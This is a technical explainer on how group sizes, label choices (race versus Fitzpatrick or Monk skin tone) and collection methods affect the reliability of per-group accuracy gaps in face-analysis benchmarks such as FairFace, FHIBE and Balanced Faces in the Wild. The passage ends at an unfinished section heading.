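# Group sizes in intersectional face-analysis benchmarks: balance, capping and the reliability of accuracy gaps

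## What a per-group accuracy test measures

Face-analysis software finds faces in photographs, estimates how old a person looks, or judges whether two pictures show the same person. Developers and outside testers measure its accuracy by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of photographs with known answers, and counting the mistakes. A per-group test counts the mistakes separately for different groups of people. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) calls this a disaggregated evaluation and compares it to the US Food and Drug Administration's rule that clinical trials report results by race, gender and age.

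Groups can be based on one attribute or several. An intersectional group consists of the people who share one value on each of several attributes, such as women over 70 labelled Middle Eastern. *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models* (Krug and Stober, 2025) crosses the seven race categories, nine age bands and two genders of FairFace, a large public set of labelled face photographs, to get 126 such groups. Each extra attribute leaves fewer images per group, and accuracy measured on few images can be far from the true accuracy. The size of this error depends mainly on the group size, which is the number of test items in the group. Those items may be images, people or pairs of images, depending on the task.

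### What counts as an error

Face detection software draws a rectangle around each face it finds in a picture, and the tester compares it with a reference rectangle. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union, the area that the two rectangles share divided by the area that they cover together. Two squares 100 pixels wide, one of them shifted 20 pixels sideways, share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, which gives 0.67. A shift of 50 pixels gives 0.33. The tester sets a threshold, often 0.5, and a rectangle that scores at or above it counts as a hit. A rectangle drawn where there is no face can't be assigned to a demographic group, so per-group results for detection usually concern missed faces. Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) score each group in *WIDER-FAIR*, a set of 16,256 images for testing detectors, by its recall, the share of its faces that the detector found.

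Face classification attaches a label to a face once a detector has found it. For gender, the software typically outputs one of two labels, which counts as an error if it differs from the benchmark's label. The benchmark's label is itself a human judgement. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) based its gender labels on names, titles and appearance. If a benchmark label is wrong, a correct answer is counted as an error, and in a group of 25 images one such error lowers measured accuracy by 4 percentage points.

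Accuracy is less clear-cut for age. If the software picks an age band, placing a 29-year-old among the thirty-somethings counts as the same error as placing them among the over-70s. If it outputs years, testers can report the mean absolute error (the average distance from the true age) or the share of estimates that fall within some distance of it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported both in 2014. The best algorithm came within five years of the true age for 67% of images, with a mean absolute error of 4.3 years. A decade later NIST reported a mean absolute error of 3.1 years on the same database of visa photos. An age check in a shop needs only a yes or a no. Under the "Challenge 25" rule, a customer passes without showing proof of age if the estimate clears 25, and a false positive is an under-age customer who passes. The lowest false positive rate in NIST's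 May 2026 results was 0.017, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

In face verification, each test item is a pair of images, and the software predicts whether both show the same person. *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (Fogliato, Patil and Perona, 2023) treats this task as one of a wider family of matching problems. The software computes a similarity score for each pair and accepts the pair if the score reaches a threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that it rejects, and the false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that it accepts. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate, so a single accuracy figure means little unless the threshold is also reported.

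For the false-match results on its *FRTE Demographics* page (Face Recognition Technology Evaluation), NIST sets one threshold per algorithm for all groups, so that 3 in 100,000 different-person pairs pass overall. If different-person pairs from one region tend to score higher than those from another, more of them pass and that region has a higher false match rate, even when every photograph is excellent. False non-matches depend much more on how the photograph is taken, including too little light on dark skin, too much on fair skin, or a camera that isn't tilted for a very tall or very short traveller. A tester who reports only one of the two rates can therefore miss a gap in the other. The two errors also have different consequences. In NIST's examples, a false non-match makes a phone owner try a second time, while a false match in a one-to-many search, which compares one photograph with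 a whole gallery, puts the wrong person on a list of candidates.

Most products run these tasks in sequence, so a tester has to decide how to score images on which an early step fails. Suppose a group has 100 images, the detector misses 10 faces, and the classifier labels 81 of the remaining 90 correctly. Accuracy is 90% if the tester drops the missed faces and 81% if the tester counts them as errors. Barocas and colleagues warn that a test built only from images with detected faces will not uncover gaps in detection. The MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* project page describes a real case, in which some companies' software did not find Joy Buolamwini's face at all, while other software found it and labelled it male.

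### Why single attributes can hide a failure

Overall accuracy is an average weighted by group size, so a small group has little effect on it. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a benchmark with 90 items from group A and 10 from group B. Software that is right on every item from A and wrong on every item from B scores 90% overall. Measuring accuracy separately for each group gives 100% for A and 0% for B.

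Accuracy for "women" is also an average, over women of every age and skin tone, so it can hide differences among them. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme example. In an imaginary population split evenly by race (black or white) and by gender, a classifier gives a positive result only to black men and white women. Half of the men, half of the women, half of the black people and half of the white people get a positive result, but no black women do. If a positive result stands for a correct one, a table by race and a table by gender would both show 50% accuracy in every row.

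Two combinations fail in that example, black women and white men, and with four groups of equal size it could not be otherwise. If women and men have equal accuracy, and darker and lighter faces do too, then darker-skinned women must do exactly as well as lighter-skinned men. One group failing alone would pull down both the figure for women and the figure for darker faces, and somebody would notice. With unequal groups this protection goes. Here are invented results for a gender classifier on 2,150 images:

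| Correct answers | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker skin | 30 of 50 (60%) | 285 of 300 (95%) | 315 of 350 (90%) |
| Lighter skin | 285 of 300 (95%) | 1,335 of 1,500 (89%) | 1,620 of 1,800 (90%) |
| Both | 315 of 350 (90%) | 1,620 of 1,800 (90%) | 1,935 of 2,150 (90%) |

Accuracy is exactly 90% for women, men, darker faces and lighter faces, but only 60% for darker-skinned women. The totals for women and for darker faces hide this group's 20 errors because each also includes 300 images at 95%. The 1,500 lighter-skinned men, at 89%, bring the totals for men and for lighter faces down to the same 90%. Exact ties like these are contrived, but near-ties arise much more easily, especially when the failing group is small.

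In real cases, testing by a single attribute tends to understate a failure rather than hide it completely. Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial classifiers and found gaps of up to 21 points by gender or skin type alone. In the worst classifier, the gap between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men was 34 points. NIST found that accuracy in age estimation also depends on gender, region of birth and age, and on interactions among them.

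One remedy is to measure every combination directly. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) describes the standard method, which is to sort the test items into groups and calculate each group's results from its own items alone. It identifies small samples as the main difficulty. Even WIDER-FAIR, with just four ethnic categories and two sexes, has 6,211 images in its largest group but only 609 in its smallest.

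### The benchmark as a sample

The 60% score fully describes how the software did on those 50 photographs of darker-skinned women. It needs no margin of error for that purpose, because a face classifier ordinarily gives the same output each time it gets the same image. People who read benchmarks usually want to know how the software would do on other darker-skinned women. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice on statistical models for AI testing, calls the first quantity benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. It notes that two systems may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

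To estimate accuracy on a wider population from accuracy on the test items, a tester needs an assumption about where the items came from. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) assumes they are random draws from an unseen, effectively infinite population of similar items. Miller and NIST both write about language models answering questions, but the same assumption applies to face software labeling photographs.

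A given set of test faces may not be a random sample of the population of interest, which Barocas and colleagues define as the people who have encountered the system or will encounter it, in the conditions where they do so. Well-lit frontal portraits, however many there are, do not represent what a shop's wall-mounted camera records. Moussi and colleagues excluded every image that had a face with extreme blur, extreme occlusion or an area under 0.15% of the picture. This was reasonable, since hard photographs might be more common in some groups than in others and so distort the comparison, but it means that recall was measured on fairly easy faces. A standard error accounts only for chance variation in which faces are sampled, so the real uncertainty about how software will perform in use is generally larger than any figure that the formulas below produce.

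### The standard error of an accuracy and of a gap

Take one group with *n* images, and let *p* be the software's true accuracy on the population behind it. Score each image 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error. A single score has mean *p* and variance *p*(1−*p*). Averaging *n* independent scores divides the variance by *n*, and taking the square root returns it to the units of accuracy:

SE = √( *p*(1−*p*) / *n* )

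This is the standard error, the typical difference between measured and true accuracy due to testing only a sample. Since *p* is unknown, the tester substitutes the measured accuracy. At 90% accuracy, the standard error is 3 percentage points with 100 images and 1.5 with 400; halving it takes four times as many images. For the darker-skinned women in the table, at 60% accuracy on 50 images, it is 6.9 points. For age estimates, where the score is a number of years rather than 0 or 1, the measured variance of the scores replaces *p*(1−*p*).

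An accuracy gap is the difference between two such estimates, and each brings its own luck. When the groups have no images or people in common, the variances add:

SE of the gap = √( *p*₁(1−*p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1−*p*₂)/*n*₂ )

Miller recommends a different formula for comparing two models that answer the same questions, because taking the difference question by question cancels some of the noise. This formula suits comparisons of two face classifiers on the same group, but it does not help in comparing two groups, since a photograph of a 75-year-old woman has no natural counterpart among photographs of young men.

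*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) assesses a gap by dividing it by its standard error. If there is no true difference, the ratio falls beyond ±1.96 about 5% of the time. In the table, accuracy is 35 points lower for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned women, with a standard error of 7.0. The ratio is about 5, so fifty images are enough to detect a gap that large.

Most gaps are smaller, and the precision with which they can be measured depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. Krug and Stober counted 22 images of women over 70 labelled Middle Eastern in FairFace's training set, and 2,972 of women aged 20 to 29 labelled White. If the true accuracy is 90% for both, the small group contributes 0.09/22, or 0.00409, to the sum under the root. The large group contributes 0.09/2,972, or 0.00003, less than 1% of the total. The standard error of the gap is 6.4 points,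 and it would still be 6.4 points if the large group had a million images. Another 22 images of the older women would reduce it to 4.6 points. With only 22 images, each mistake changes the small group's accuracy by 4.5 points, and software that works equally well on both groups will show a gap of more than 6 points over a quarter of the time.

Both formulas require independent items. Ten photographs of one person are not ten independent tests. In verification, one photograph can appear in many pairs, so those pairs are not independent either. Fogliato and colleagues say researchers have often overlooked this dependence between pairs.

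### The decisions behind a group's size

A benchmark's builder mostly determines what the test can measure before running any software. The first choice, according to Barocas and colleagues, is the goal. A test meant to give conclusive evidence about people in general needs roughly balanced groups with enough data in each. They class most of the well-known evaluations as exploratory, which is a looser standard. The builder then chooses the attributes and their categories. With a fixed stock of images, each added attribute with two categories doubles the number of groups and halves their average size, which raises the typical standard error by about 41%.

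Few image sources supply all groups equally, so the builder may cap the number of images kept per group and drop the surplus at random. Once the group sizes are fixed, the tester can compute a margin of error for each group's accuracy and for each gap between groups. The tester has to widen these margins where several images show the same person or several pairs share a photograph. In a comparison of 126 groups, some will look bad by luck. The tester can merge groups that are too small to measure directly, leave them out, or use partial pooling, which estimates a small group's accuracy partly from its own data and partly from related groups. Someone then has to decide which figures to publish, and with what counts and margins, and a buyer or regulator has to decide how much to conclude from them.

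## Choosing the attributes and categories that define the groups

The number of groups is the product of the number of categories in each attribute, which for FairFace is 7 × 9 × 2 = 126. Adding skin type on a six-point scale raises this to 756, and a ten-point scale raises it to 1,260, without adding any images. *FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019) describes a set of 108,501 photographs, an average of 861 per group with 126 groups, 144 with 756 and 86 with 1,260. The shortage is worst in groups that are already small. Splitting the 22 training images of women over 70 labelled Middle Eastern across six skin types would leave an average of fewer than four per group.

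Most builders use far fewer groups. Buolamwini and Gebru crossed two skin categories with two genders to get four. Moussi and colleagues crossed four ethnicities with two sexes to get eight. *Balancing Biases and Preserving Privacy on Balanced Faces in the Wild* (Robinson, Qin and colleagues, 2021) did the same for a verification benchmark with 100 people in each group. Builders can compute accuracy gaps only along labelled attributes. They can merge fine categories later, but splitting a coarse one means labelling the images again.

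### Skin type or race

The main dispute over attributes is whether to group faces by skin type or by race. Buolamwini and Gebru chose skin type for their benchmark of 1,270 members of parliament. They argued that people within one racial category vary widely, so a test on lighter-skinned Black faces doesn't represent darker-skinned ones. They also argued that racial categories differ between countries and change over time. Skin type also affects the photograph, because default camera settings favour lighter skin and a badly exposed face is harder for software to analyse.

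In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu (2021) measured how consistently face datasets apply race labels. They trained a classifier on each of four datasets that use the categories Black, White, East Asian and South Asian, then compared its predictions with the labels in all four. The classifier trained on Balanced Faces in the Wild matched 90% of the labels in its own dataset but only 72% in the other three. For FairFace, the figures were 86% and 81%. The disagreements were concentrated on particular people.

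Khan and Fu also ran the four classifiers on photographs from eight ethnic groups. They measured the classifiers' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when they agree no more than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.94 for Icelanders but 0.49 for Sardinians, and 0.96 for Koreans but 0.47 for Filipinos. These values are rough because each group had only 27 to 49 photographs, but the differences are large. "White" can evidently cover different people in two benchmarks, so comparing their accuracy figures for White faces is risky.

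Kärkkäinen and Joo argue for grouping faces by race rather than skin colour. They point out that lighting changes apparent skin colour and that a person's skin can change over time. Mainly, they object that skin colour is a single dimension, while race as they define it involves several physical traits. In FairFace, measured skin colour could not separate East Asian from White faces. Yet in their tests, a gender classifier trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, averaged 88% accuracy on White faces and 77% on East Asian faces. A benchmark grouped by skin colour alone would have pooled most of those faces, so the gap would not have shown up.

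Moussi and colleagues also chose perceived ethnicity rather than skin tone for WIDER-FAIR, because lighting varies so much across their source images that two photographs of Barack Obama show him with visibly different skin tones. They add that EU law generally defines the protected attribute as racial or ethnic origin, not skin tone.

Good evidence supports the lighting objection, at least for skin tone computed from pixels. In *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics*, Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021) measured the facial skin of 345 volunteers with a colorimeter, a hand-held device that supplies its own light. They compared the readings with photographs taken in one test facility, on various cameras and days. Across the photographs, the lightness of a single person's face ranged over 38 or 39 units on average, three times the 13-unit difference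 between the averages for Black and White volunteers. That comparison overstates the error a little, since a range over some 18 photographs per person is wider than the typical error in one. But the correlation between photograph and colorimeter was only 0.45. It rose to 0.92 when they used one camera and corrected for a grey background, which is impossible with pictures gathered from the web.

Poor skin measurements can also make race look like the cause of a gap. Howard and colleagues simulated face-matching scores that depended on gender, age and true skin lightness, but not on race. They then used a standard statistical procedure to select the attributes that explained the scores. With the colorimeter readings, the procedure selected lightness in 97% of runs and race in 17%. With lightness measured from the uncontrolled photographs, it selected lightness in 29% and race in 99.6%. Race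 is correlated with true lightness, so it was a better proxy for it than the noisy photograph measurements. When a study of web photographs attributes a gap to race rather than skin tone, the result may therefore be due to poor measurement of skin tone.

Skin tone and race or ethnicity are not interchangeable. Skin tone is the better choice for a suspected problem with image exposure, and race or ethnicity is better for a discrimination claim or for failures tied to facial features. A builder who has both labels can cross each with gender separately. With two genders, seven races and ten skin tones, this gives 14 groups by race and 20 by skin tone, instead of the 140 produced by crossing all three attributes, but it can miss a failure confined to one combination of race and skin tone.

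### The Fitzpatrick and Monk scales

The Fitzpatrick scale comes from dermatology. The 1975 version had four types and helped doctors set doses of ultraviolet light for white patients. A 1988 revision added two types for darker skin. People's answers to questions about sunburn and tanning determine their type, from type I ("always burns, never tans") to type VI (never burns, deeply pigmented). Three of the six types can apply to people perceived as White, so the categories for everyone else are coarse.

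Fitzpatrick skin type depends partly on how a person tans, which an annotator can't see in a photograph. Howard and colleagues therefore argue that labels assigned from photographs are not Fitzpatrick types, including the final labels a dermatologist gave in Buolamwini and Gebru's benchmark. Among Howard and colleagues' 345 volunteers, even Fitzpatrick type self-reported by questionnaire explained only 48% of the variance in measured skin lightness, while a division into Black and White explained 72%.

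The Monk scale, by Ellis Monk of Harvard University, has ten colours, shown as flat swatches or shaded spheres, and the annotator picks the closest match. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023), a Google paper that Monk co-wrote, presents ten as a compromise between Fitzpatrick's six types and an older chart of 36 shades that overloads annotators. *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (Cook, Howard and colleagues, 2024) notes that the method behind the ten colours is not public. Cook and colleagues had volunteers rate their own skin and compared the ratings with colorimeter readings. One Monk step corresponded to 7.4 units of lightness and one Fitzpatrick step to 14.7, so the Monk scale is about twice as fine. Cook and colleagues' own ten-colour scale, built from 2,517 skin measurements,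 was finer still at 4.9 units per step.

Papers sometimes confuse the Fitzpatrick and Monk skin-tone scales. *Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection* (Ezeakunne, Olabamipe and colleagues, 2026) merges "Fitzpatrick scales 1–3, 4–6, and 7–10" into light, medium and dark. The Fitzpatrick scale stops at six, and ten points fit the Monk scale, so the number of points is a safer guide than the name. The error could mislead anyone who combines results, because tones 4 to 6 are "medium" in that paper while types IV to VI are "darker" in Buolamwini and Gebru's.

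Merging the points of a skin-tone scale into broader categories makes the labels more reliable. Buolamwini and Gebru combined types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker because labels made from photographs might be off by one type. Errors of that size are common. For *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) had additional annotators rate 1,000 people on the Monk scale, following a ten-page protocol with reference photographs. Pairs of annotators chose the same tone 38.8% of the time and came within one tone 88% of the time. If a benchmark treated each of the ten tones as a separate group, a second annotator would put most people in a different group.

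With two groups, tones 1 to 5 and 6 to 10, a disagreement matters only if it crosses the boundary between tones 5 and 6. About 49% of those comparisons differed by exactly one tone. If these one-tone disagreements were spread evenly over the nine boundaries between tones, about 5.5% of all comparisons would cross the middle boundary, as would some of the 12% that differed by more than one tone.

Matias and colleagues also report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.935, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is compatible with the 38.8% because alpha gives credit for near misses, and because the sample took 100 people from each tone, so most pairs of people were easy to put in order. Exact agreement is the better guide for someone planning ten groups.

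A boundary between groups does the least harm where few people fall near it. Buolamwini and Gebru chose countries at opposite ends of the skin-type range partly for this reason. In *FACET* (2023), a benchmark of photographs of people with Monk skin tone labels, most labels fall between tones 3 and 6, so a cut at the middle of the scale would run through the tones where labels are most concentrated. Merging skin types also puts type IV in the same group as type VI, so good results on one can hide bad results on the other.

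### Annotators, models and self-reports

The builder also has to decide who assigns the labels. Schumann and colleagues collected 25 skin-tone ratings per image, five each from Brazil, Ghana, Hungary, India and the Philippines, and took the median. For 18 of 19 photographed subjects, the median was within one point of Monk's own label. Ratings still varied by region. In a smaller study with professional photographers, the photographers in India tended to place some subjects at tones 3 to 5, while those in the United States placed the same subjects at 5 to 7. For difficult images, the paper recommends at least ten ratings, two from each of five regions, instead of the usual total of three.

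More ratings can't remove a bias that all the raters share. Cook and colleagues showed photographs of eight people to about 1,500 raters. At equal measured lightness, raters of every race placed subjects who identified as Black about two Monk steps darker than subjects who identified as White. Eight faces are too few to establish the size of the effect. The choice of camera affected the ratings surprisingly little. One device made faces 21.7 units darker than another did, but the ratings moved by less than a third of a Monk step. Human skin-tone labels therefore seem less sensitive to lighting than defenders of race labels fear, although these were indoor photographs from biometric cameras, and night scenes and stage lights may be harder to rate. The influence of race on the labels seems to be a bigger problem than defenders of skin-tone labels would like. *Skin Deep* (2023) found that annotators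 agreed more about faces than about patches of skin, perhaps partly because they shared assumptions about race.

Race labels usually come from annotators as well, and builders tend to discard the cases they can't settle. For FairFace, three crowd workers labelled each face, and at least two had to agree. If all three disagreed, three more workers labelled the face, and it was dropped if they all disagreed too. Kärkkäinen and Joo then trained a model on the labels and rechecked by hand every face where the model's prediction differed from the label. Robinson and colleagues used software to propose people for each group from their names and faces, and kept only those accepted by all four human checkers. WIDER-FAIR had a single annotator, who could mark a face "Undetermined" or "Other", and any photograph containing such a face was removed.

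Discarding doubtful cases makes the labels cleaner, but the faces that remain are more typical of their category than people in general are. Khan and Fu suspect this is true of the category Black, on which their four classifiers agreed most. The classifiers agreed much less on Ethiopian faces, which a geographical definition could include, than on Gambian ones (0.58 against 0.89). Checking the labels for consistency will not reveal the problem. Moussi and colleagues found that a simple classifier could recover most of WIDER-FAIR's labels from numerical summaries of the faces, but labels from an annotator who made the same mistake every time would pass that test too.

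Models are the cheapest labellers, but they can be very inaccurate for some categories. Kärkkäinen and Joo tested their FairFace model on photographs from Twitter, news media and protests that human annotators had also labelled. The model's race label matched the annotators' for 93% of White faces, 82% of Black faces, 38% of Southeast Asian faces and 25% of Latino faces. Its age band matched theirs for 54% of all faces. Schumann and colleagues point out that a labelling model also usually needs a face detector to run first, so a face that the detector misses gets no label.

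The people in the photographs can label themselves if the benchmark's builder is in contact with them. Self-reports are the natural source for age and gender identity. For race, the choice between self-reports and observers' labels depends on the research question, because software may treat people who identify as Black differently from people whom strangers see as Black. Self-reports do not make skin-tone labels reliable. In Cook and colleagues' first study, White volunteers rated themselves more than one Monk step lighter than Black volunteers with the same measured lightness. Showing the scale on a white background instead of a grey one shifted the answers by another 0.7 of a step.

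### How label errors swamp a small group

A low rate of label errors can leave a small group mostly mislabelled if an adjacent group is large. For example, the group of Middle Eastern women over 70 has 22 true members. If the next younger age band had 1,000 images and annotators placed 3% of them one band too high, 30 younger women would enter the oldest group. That group would then appear to have 52 images, of which 30 (58%) would be mislabelled. The same error rate in the other direction would move less than one image.

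In general, if a share *e* of a neighbour's *N* images strays into a group with *n* true members, and none of those members leaves, the wrongly placed share of the group is

*eN* / (*eN* + *n*)

Keeping it below 10% in this example requires an error rate under 0.25%, or about two images in 1,000. Collecting more images of both kinds does not help, because *N* and *n* then grow together.

Suppose the software's true accuracy is 70% on the older women and 95% on the younger ones. It would average 84% on the mixed group of 52, so a gap of 25 percentage points would appear as 11. The standard error would fall from 9.8 points with 22 images to 5.0 with 52, so the estimate would look more precise despite being 14 points too high. Rechecking the 52 images by hand would take little time and would remove the younger women, but it would not recover older women whom annotators had placed in other groups.

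### Categories that builders merge or drop

Benchmarks leave out some categories of people. Kärkkäinen and Joo started from the US Census categories and split them further, but found very few images of Native Americans or of Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, and discarded both categories. WIDER-FAIR counted Native American faces as "Other" and so dropped the photographs they appeared in, along with everyone else in those photographs. Cook and colleagues excluded volunteers who gave their race as "Other" or did not give their gender as female or male, about 100 people in each of their two studies, because there were too few of them. Buolamwini and Gebru used two genders because the products they tested could output only two. Khan and Fu note that the common scheme of Black, White, East Asian and South Asian has no category for Indigenous Americans or people of mixed race. It also has no clear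 category for people from the Middle East and North Africa.

A group the builder drops can't be the worst group in the results, so the best-to-worst gap may be too small. It could be much too small, since people who are hard to find for a benchmark are probably also rare in the photographs used to train the software.

Merging categories keeps people in the test but can change what counts as an error. Kärkkäinen and Joo's model gave the right race label to 76% of East Asian faces and 38% of Southeast Asian faces in their external test photographs. With the two groups merged as "Asian", accuracy rose to 88% because mistaking one for the other no longer counted as an error. Merging age bands can hide low accuracy in a smaller group. The same model classified gender correctly for 97% of faces aged 50 and over, but people in their fifties can easily outnumber those over 70 in that band, so accuracy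 on the oldest women could be far lower without changing the figure much.

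## Collecting the images, and why groups come out uneven

Photographs of people over 70 are harder to find than photographs of young adults, so a builder who collects faces without selecting by group ends up with a few very large groups and many tiny ones. Builders have tried searching specifically for scarce categories, paying people to take part, fixing the number of people per group in advance, and merging existing datasets. Each method either finds too few faces of some kind or sacrifices something else to make the groups even.

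### Steering by country: FairFace

Many older face datasets used photographs of politicians and celebrities. Kärkkäinen and Joo object that politicians may be older than most people and actors better looking, and that professional photographers take the pictures in a narrow range of situations. Searching the web for a phrase such as "Asian boy" has a similar problem, because it may return stereotypical faces or celebrities. For FairFace, Kärkkäinen and Joo instead ran a face detector over YFCC100M, Yahoo's public collection of Flickr images, without choosing people in advance.

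They began with 7,125 faces drawn at random, ignoring where the photographs came from. They used labels for these faces to roughly estimate the demographic mix in each country's photographs, then adjusted how many images they took from each country so that White faces would not dominate. Once they had enough White faces from the United States and Europe, they stopped sampling there.

This method can only balance attributes that differ a lot between countries. Suppose country *c* supplies a share *w* of the images, and a fraction *p* of its faces belong to some category. The category's share of the whole dataset is the sum of *w* × *p* over all countries. The builder controls only the *w*'s, so that share always lies between the lowest and highest *p*. This range is wide for race but probably narrow for old age. If people over 70 made up 0.5% of the faces in one country's photographs and 2%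 in another's, no mix of the two could exceed 2%.

FairFace's numbers fit this explanation. Its training split has 86,744 images, with 16,527 in the largest race category, White, and 9,216 in the smallest, Middle Eastern, a ratio of 1.8. For age, Krug and Stober counted 25,598 images of people aged 20 to 29 and 842 of people over 70, a ratio of 30. The first 7,125 faces could not have helped much to reduce the age imbalance. If 1% of them were over 70, as in the finished training split, there were about 70 such faces, too few to show which countries had more.

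### Single-attribute balance and joint balance

A dataset has single-attribute balance if it has equal numbers of faces for each value of one attribute, such as race, and joint balance if it has equal numbers for each combination of its attributes. Joint balance guarantees single-attribute balance, but the reverse doesn't hold. A set of 1,000 faces can be half women and half men, and half under 50 and half over 50, with only 10 older women in it. The rest would be 490 younger women, 490 older men and 10 younger men.

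FairFace contains a milder case. Krishnan, Almadan and Rattani (2020), in *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups*, give these image counts for the training split:

| Race label | Women | Men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7,826 | 8,701 | 47% |
| Latino | 6,715 | 6,652 | 50% |
| Indian | 5,909 | 6,410 | 48% |
| East Asian | 6,141 | 6,146 | 50% |
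| Black | 6,137 | 6,096 | 50% |
| Southeast Asian | 5,183 | 5,612 | 48% |
| Middle Eastern | 2,847 | 6,369 | 31% |
| All | 40,758 | 45,986 | 47% |

Women make up 47% of the whole set but only 31% of the Middle Eastern faces. Collecting more photographs from the same countries would not correct this, because the new photographs would have the same proportion of men. The builder would have to search specifically for women from those countries.

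Adding age makes the differences much larger. If age had the same distribution in every combination of race and gender, the number of Middle Eastern women over 70 would be 842 × 2,847 / 86,744, or about 28. The actual number is 22. Most of the shortage therefore comes from the separate shortages of old people and of Middle Eastern women. A builder can do the same multiplication on a pilot sample to estimate how small the smallest groups will be before paying for the full collection.

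Further work on balancing race and gender would achieve little. Even if the 842 images of people over 70 were spread evenly over the 14 combinations of race and gender, each group would have only about 60. Kärkkäinen and Joo describe their aim as reducing bias rather than removing it, and accept that balancing every combination of attributes is infeasible for photographs taken in everyday conditions.

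Later users have sometimes used the word "balanced" more loosely. Krishnan and colleagues call the same training split balanced by gender and race, although it has three times as many White men as Middle Eastern women. *A Differentiable Distance Approximation for Fairer Image Classification* (2022) makes the age groups more even by merging FairFace's nine bands into four: 0–19, 20–29, 30–39 and 40 or over. This puts the oldest faces in the same group as those of people in their forties.

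### Recruiting people to a target: FHIBE

A builder can pay to recruit the people a benchmark lacks. Sony AI did this for the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which it released in 2025. FHIBE has 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, all of whom agreed to take part.

Hutiri and Hoag's *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (2025) gives the target as a roughly uniform spread over 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry. The number fits five age bands, five world regions and two sets of pronouns. An even spread would have put about 206 photographs, or 40 people, in each group. Outside vendors did all the recruiting. According to Sony AI's *Data Card*, Sony gave them diversity targets for the images as a whole, which they tried to meet as closely as possible. Where a group had more images than it needed, Sony dropped some at random.

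The result was far from the target. The supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025), the FHIBE paper, gives these counts. They total more than 10,318 because a photograph may show two people and a person may report several ancestries.

| Age | Images | Ancestry | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 6,057 | Africa | 5,249 |
| 30–39 | 2,468 | Asia | 4,362 |
| 40–49 | 1,031 | Europe | 929 |
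| 50–59 | 901 | Americas | 713 |
| 60 and over | 484 | Oceania | 96 |

An even spread would have given about 2,200 images to each age band and each region. People aged 60 and over got less than a quarter of that, and people with ancestry in Oceania got less than a twentieth. Oceania's 96 images are split among ten groups, an average of fewer than ten each. The split by pronoun was much more even, with 5,037 images of people who use "she" and 5,825 of people who use "he". Among skin types, only the lightest fell far short of an even share, with 533 images compared with 3,151 for the darkest.

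Hutiri and Hoag attribute the shortfalls to crowdsourcing in general. They also list the rules on who could take part:

- Participants had to be adults where they lived.
- They had to get two out of three multiple-choice questions right on an English test, with two attempts.
- They could not live in California, Illinois, Texas, Washington, mainland China or a country under US sanctions.

Some of the rules seem likely to have contributed to the shortfalls, though Hutiri and Hoag do not make these connections. An English test makes recruitment harder in Latin America and much of Europe, which supplied only 4.2% and 4.4% of the images, respectively. The four excluded states have more than a quarter of the US population. The adults-only rule excludes children, so FHIBE cannot be used to test whether a face detector misses them.

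A rule can also change who is in a group without making the group small. FHIBE excluded residents of mainland China, yet Asia was still over-represented. Its images must have come from other Asian countries or from people of Asian ancestry living elsewhere. High accuracy on FHIBE's Asian group is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy on faces in mainland China.

No rule excluded older people. The most likely explanation for their absence is that few do paid online tasks and the technical requirements put off others. Participants had to upload unedited files from a digital camera or phone released in 2011 or later, with at least eight megapixels and the camera's technical data intact.

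Older faces are scarce however the builder collects them. Faces aged 60 or over make up about 4% of FHIBE, and those aged 70 or over make up 1% of FairFace. Scarcity by region depends much more on the source. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) reports that 44.7% of FHIBE's images come from Africa, against an estimated 2.8% of those in FACET. For Europe the shares are 4.4% and 49.8%. A builder can therefore try a different source to get more African faces, but will probably have to search deliberately for faces over 70.

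Even paid recruitment leaves very fine groups with few images. Xiang and colleagues also divide FHIBE by age band, pronouns, 20 subregions of ancestry and six skin types. This gives 1,234 groups with at least one image, and the median group has nine. Since each main participant contributed about six photographs, a group of nine images may show only one or two people.

### Fixing the numbers in advance: Balanced Faces in the Wild

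Robinson and colleagues avoided uneven groups by deciding the numbers first. Balanced Faces in the Wild has 100 people in each of its eight groups and 25 photographs of each person, chosen at random from those available. That makes 2,500 images per group and 20,000 in total. Robinson and colleagues took all the images from one existing dataset, VGGFace2, so that testers could evaluate models trained on other public datasets with less risk that the test faces were in the training data.

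The equal group sizes depend on having few, broad groups, with no division by age. Adding FairFace's nine age bands would turn eight groups into 72. At 100 people per group, the builder would need 7,200 people, each with 25 photographs taken at the right age. To keep joint balance, no group could be larger than the scarcest one. If VGGFace2 had only 12 suitable Indian women over 70, every group would have to shrink to 12 people.

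Requiring 25 photographs per person also favours people who are photographed often. Groups of equal size can still differ in ways that nobody labelled. For example, if the Black women in the benchmark were on average ten years younger than the White women, the age difference could explain part of an accuracy gap between the two groups.

### Merging datasets: AI-Face

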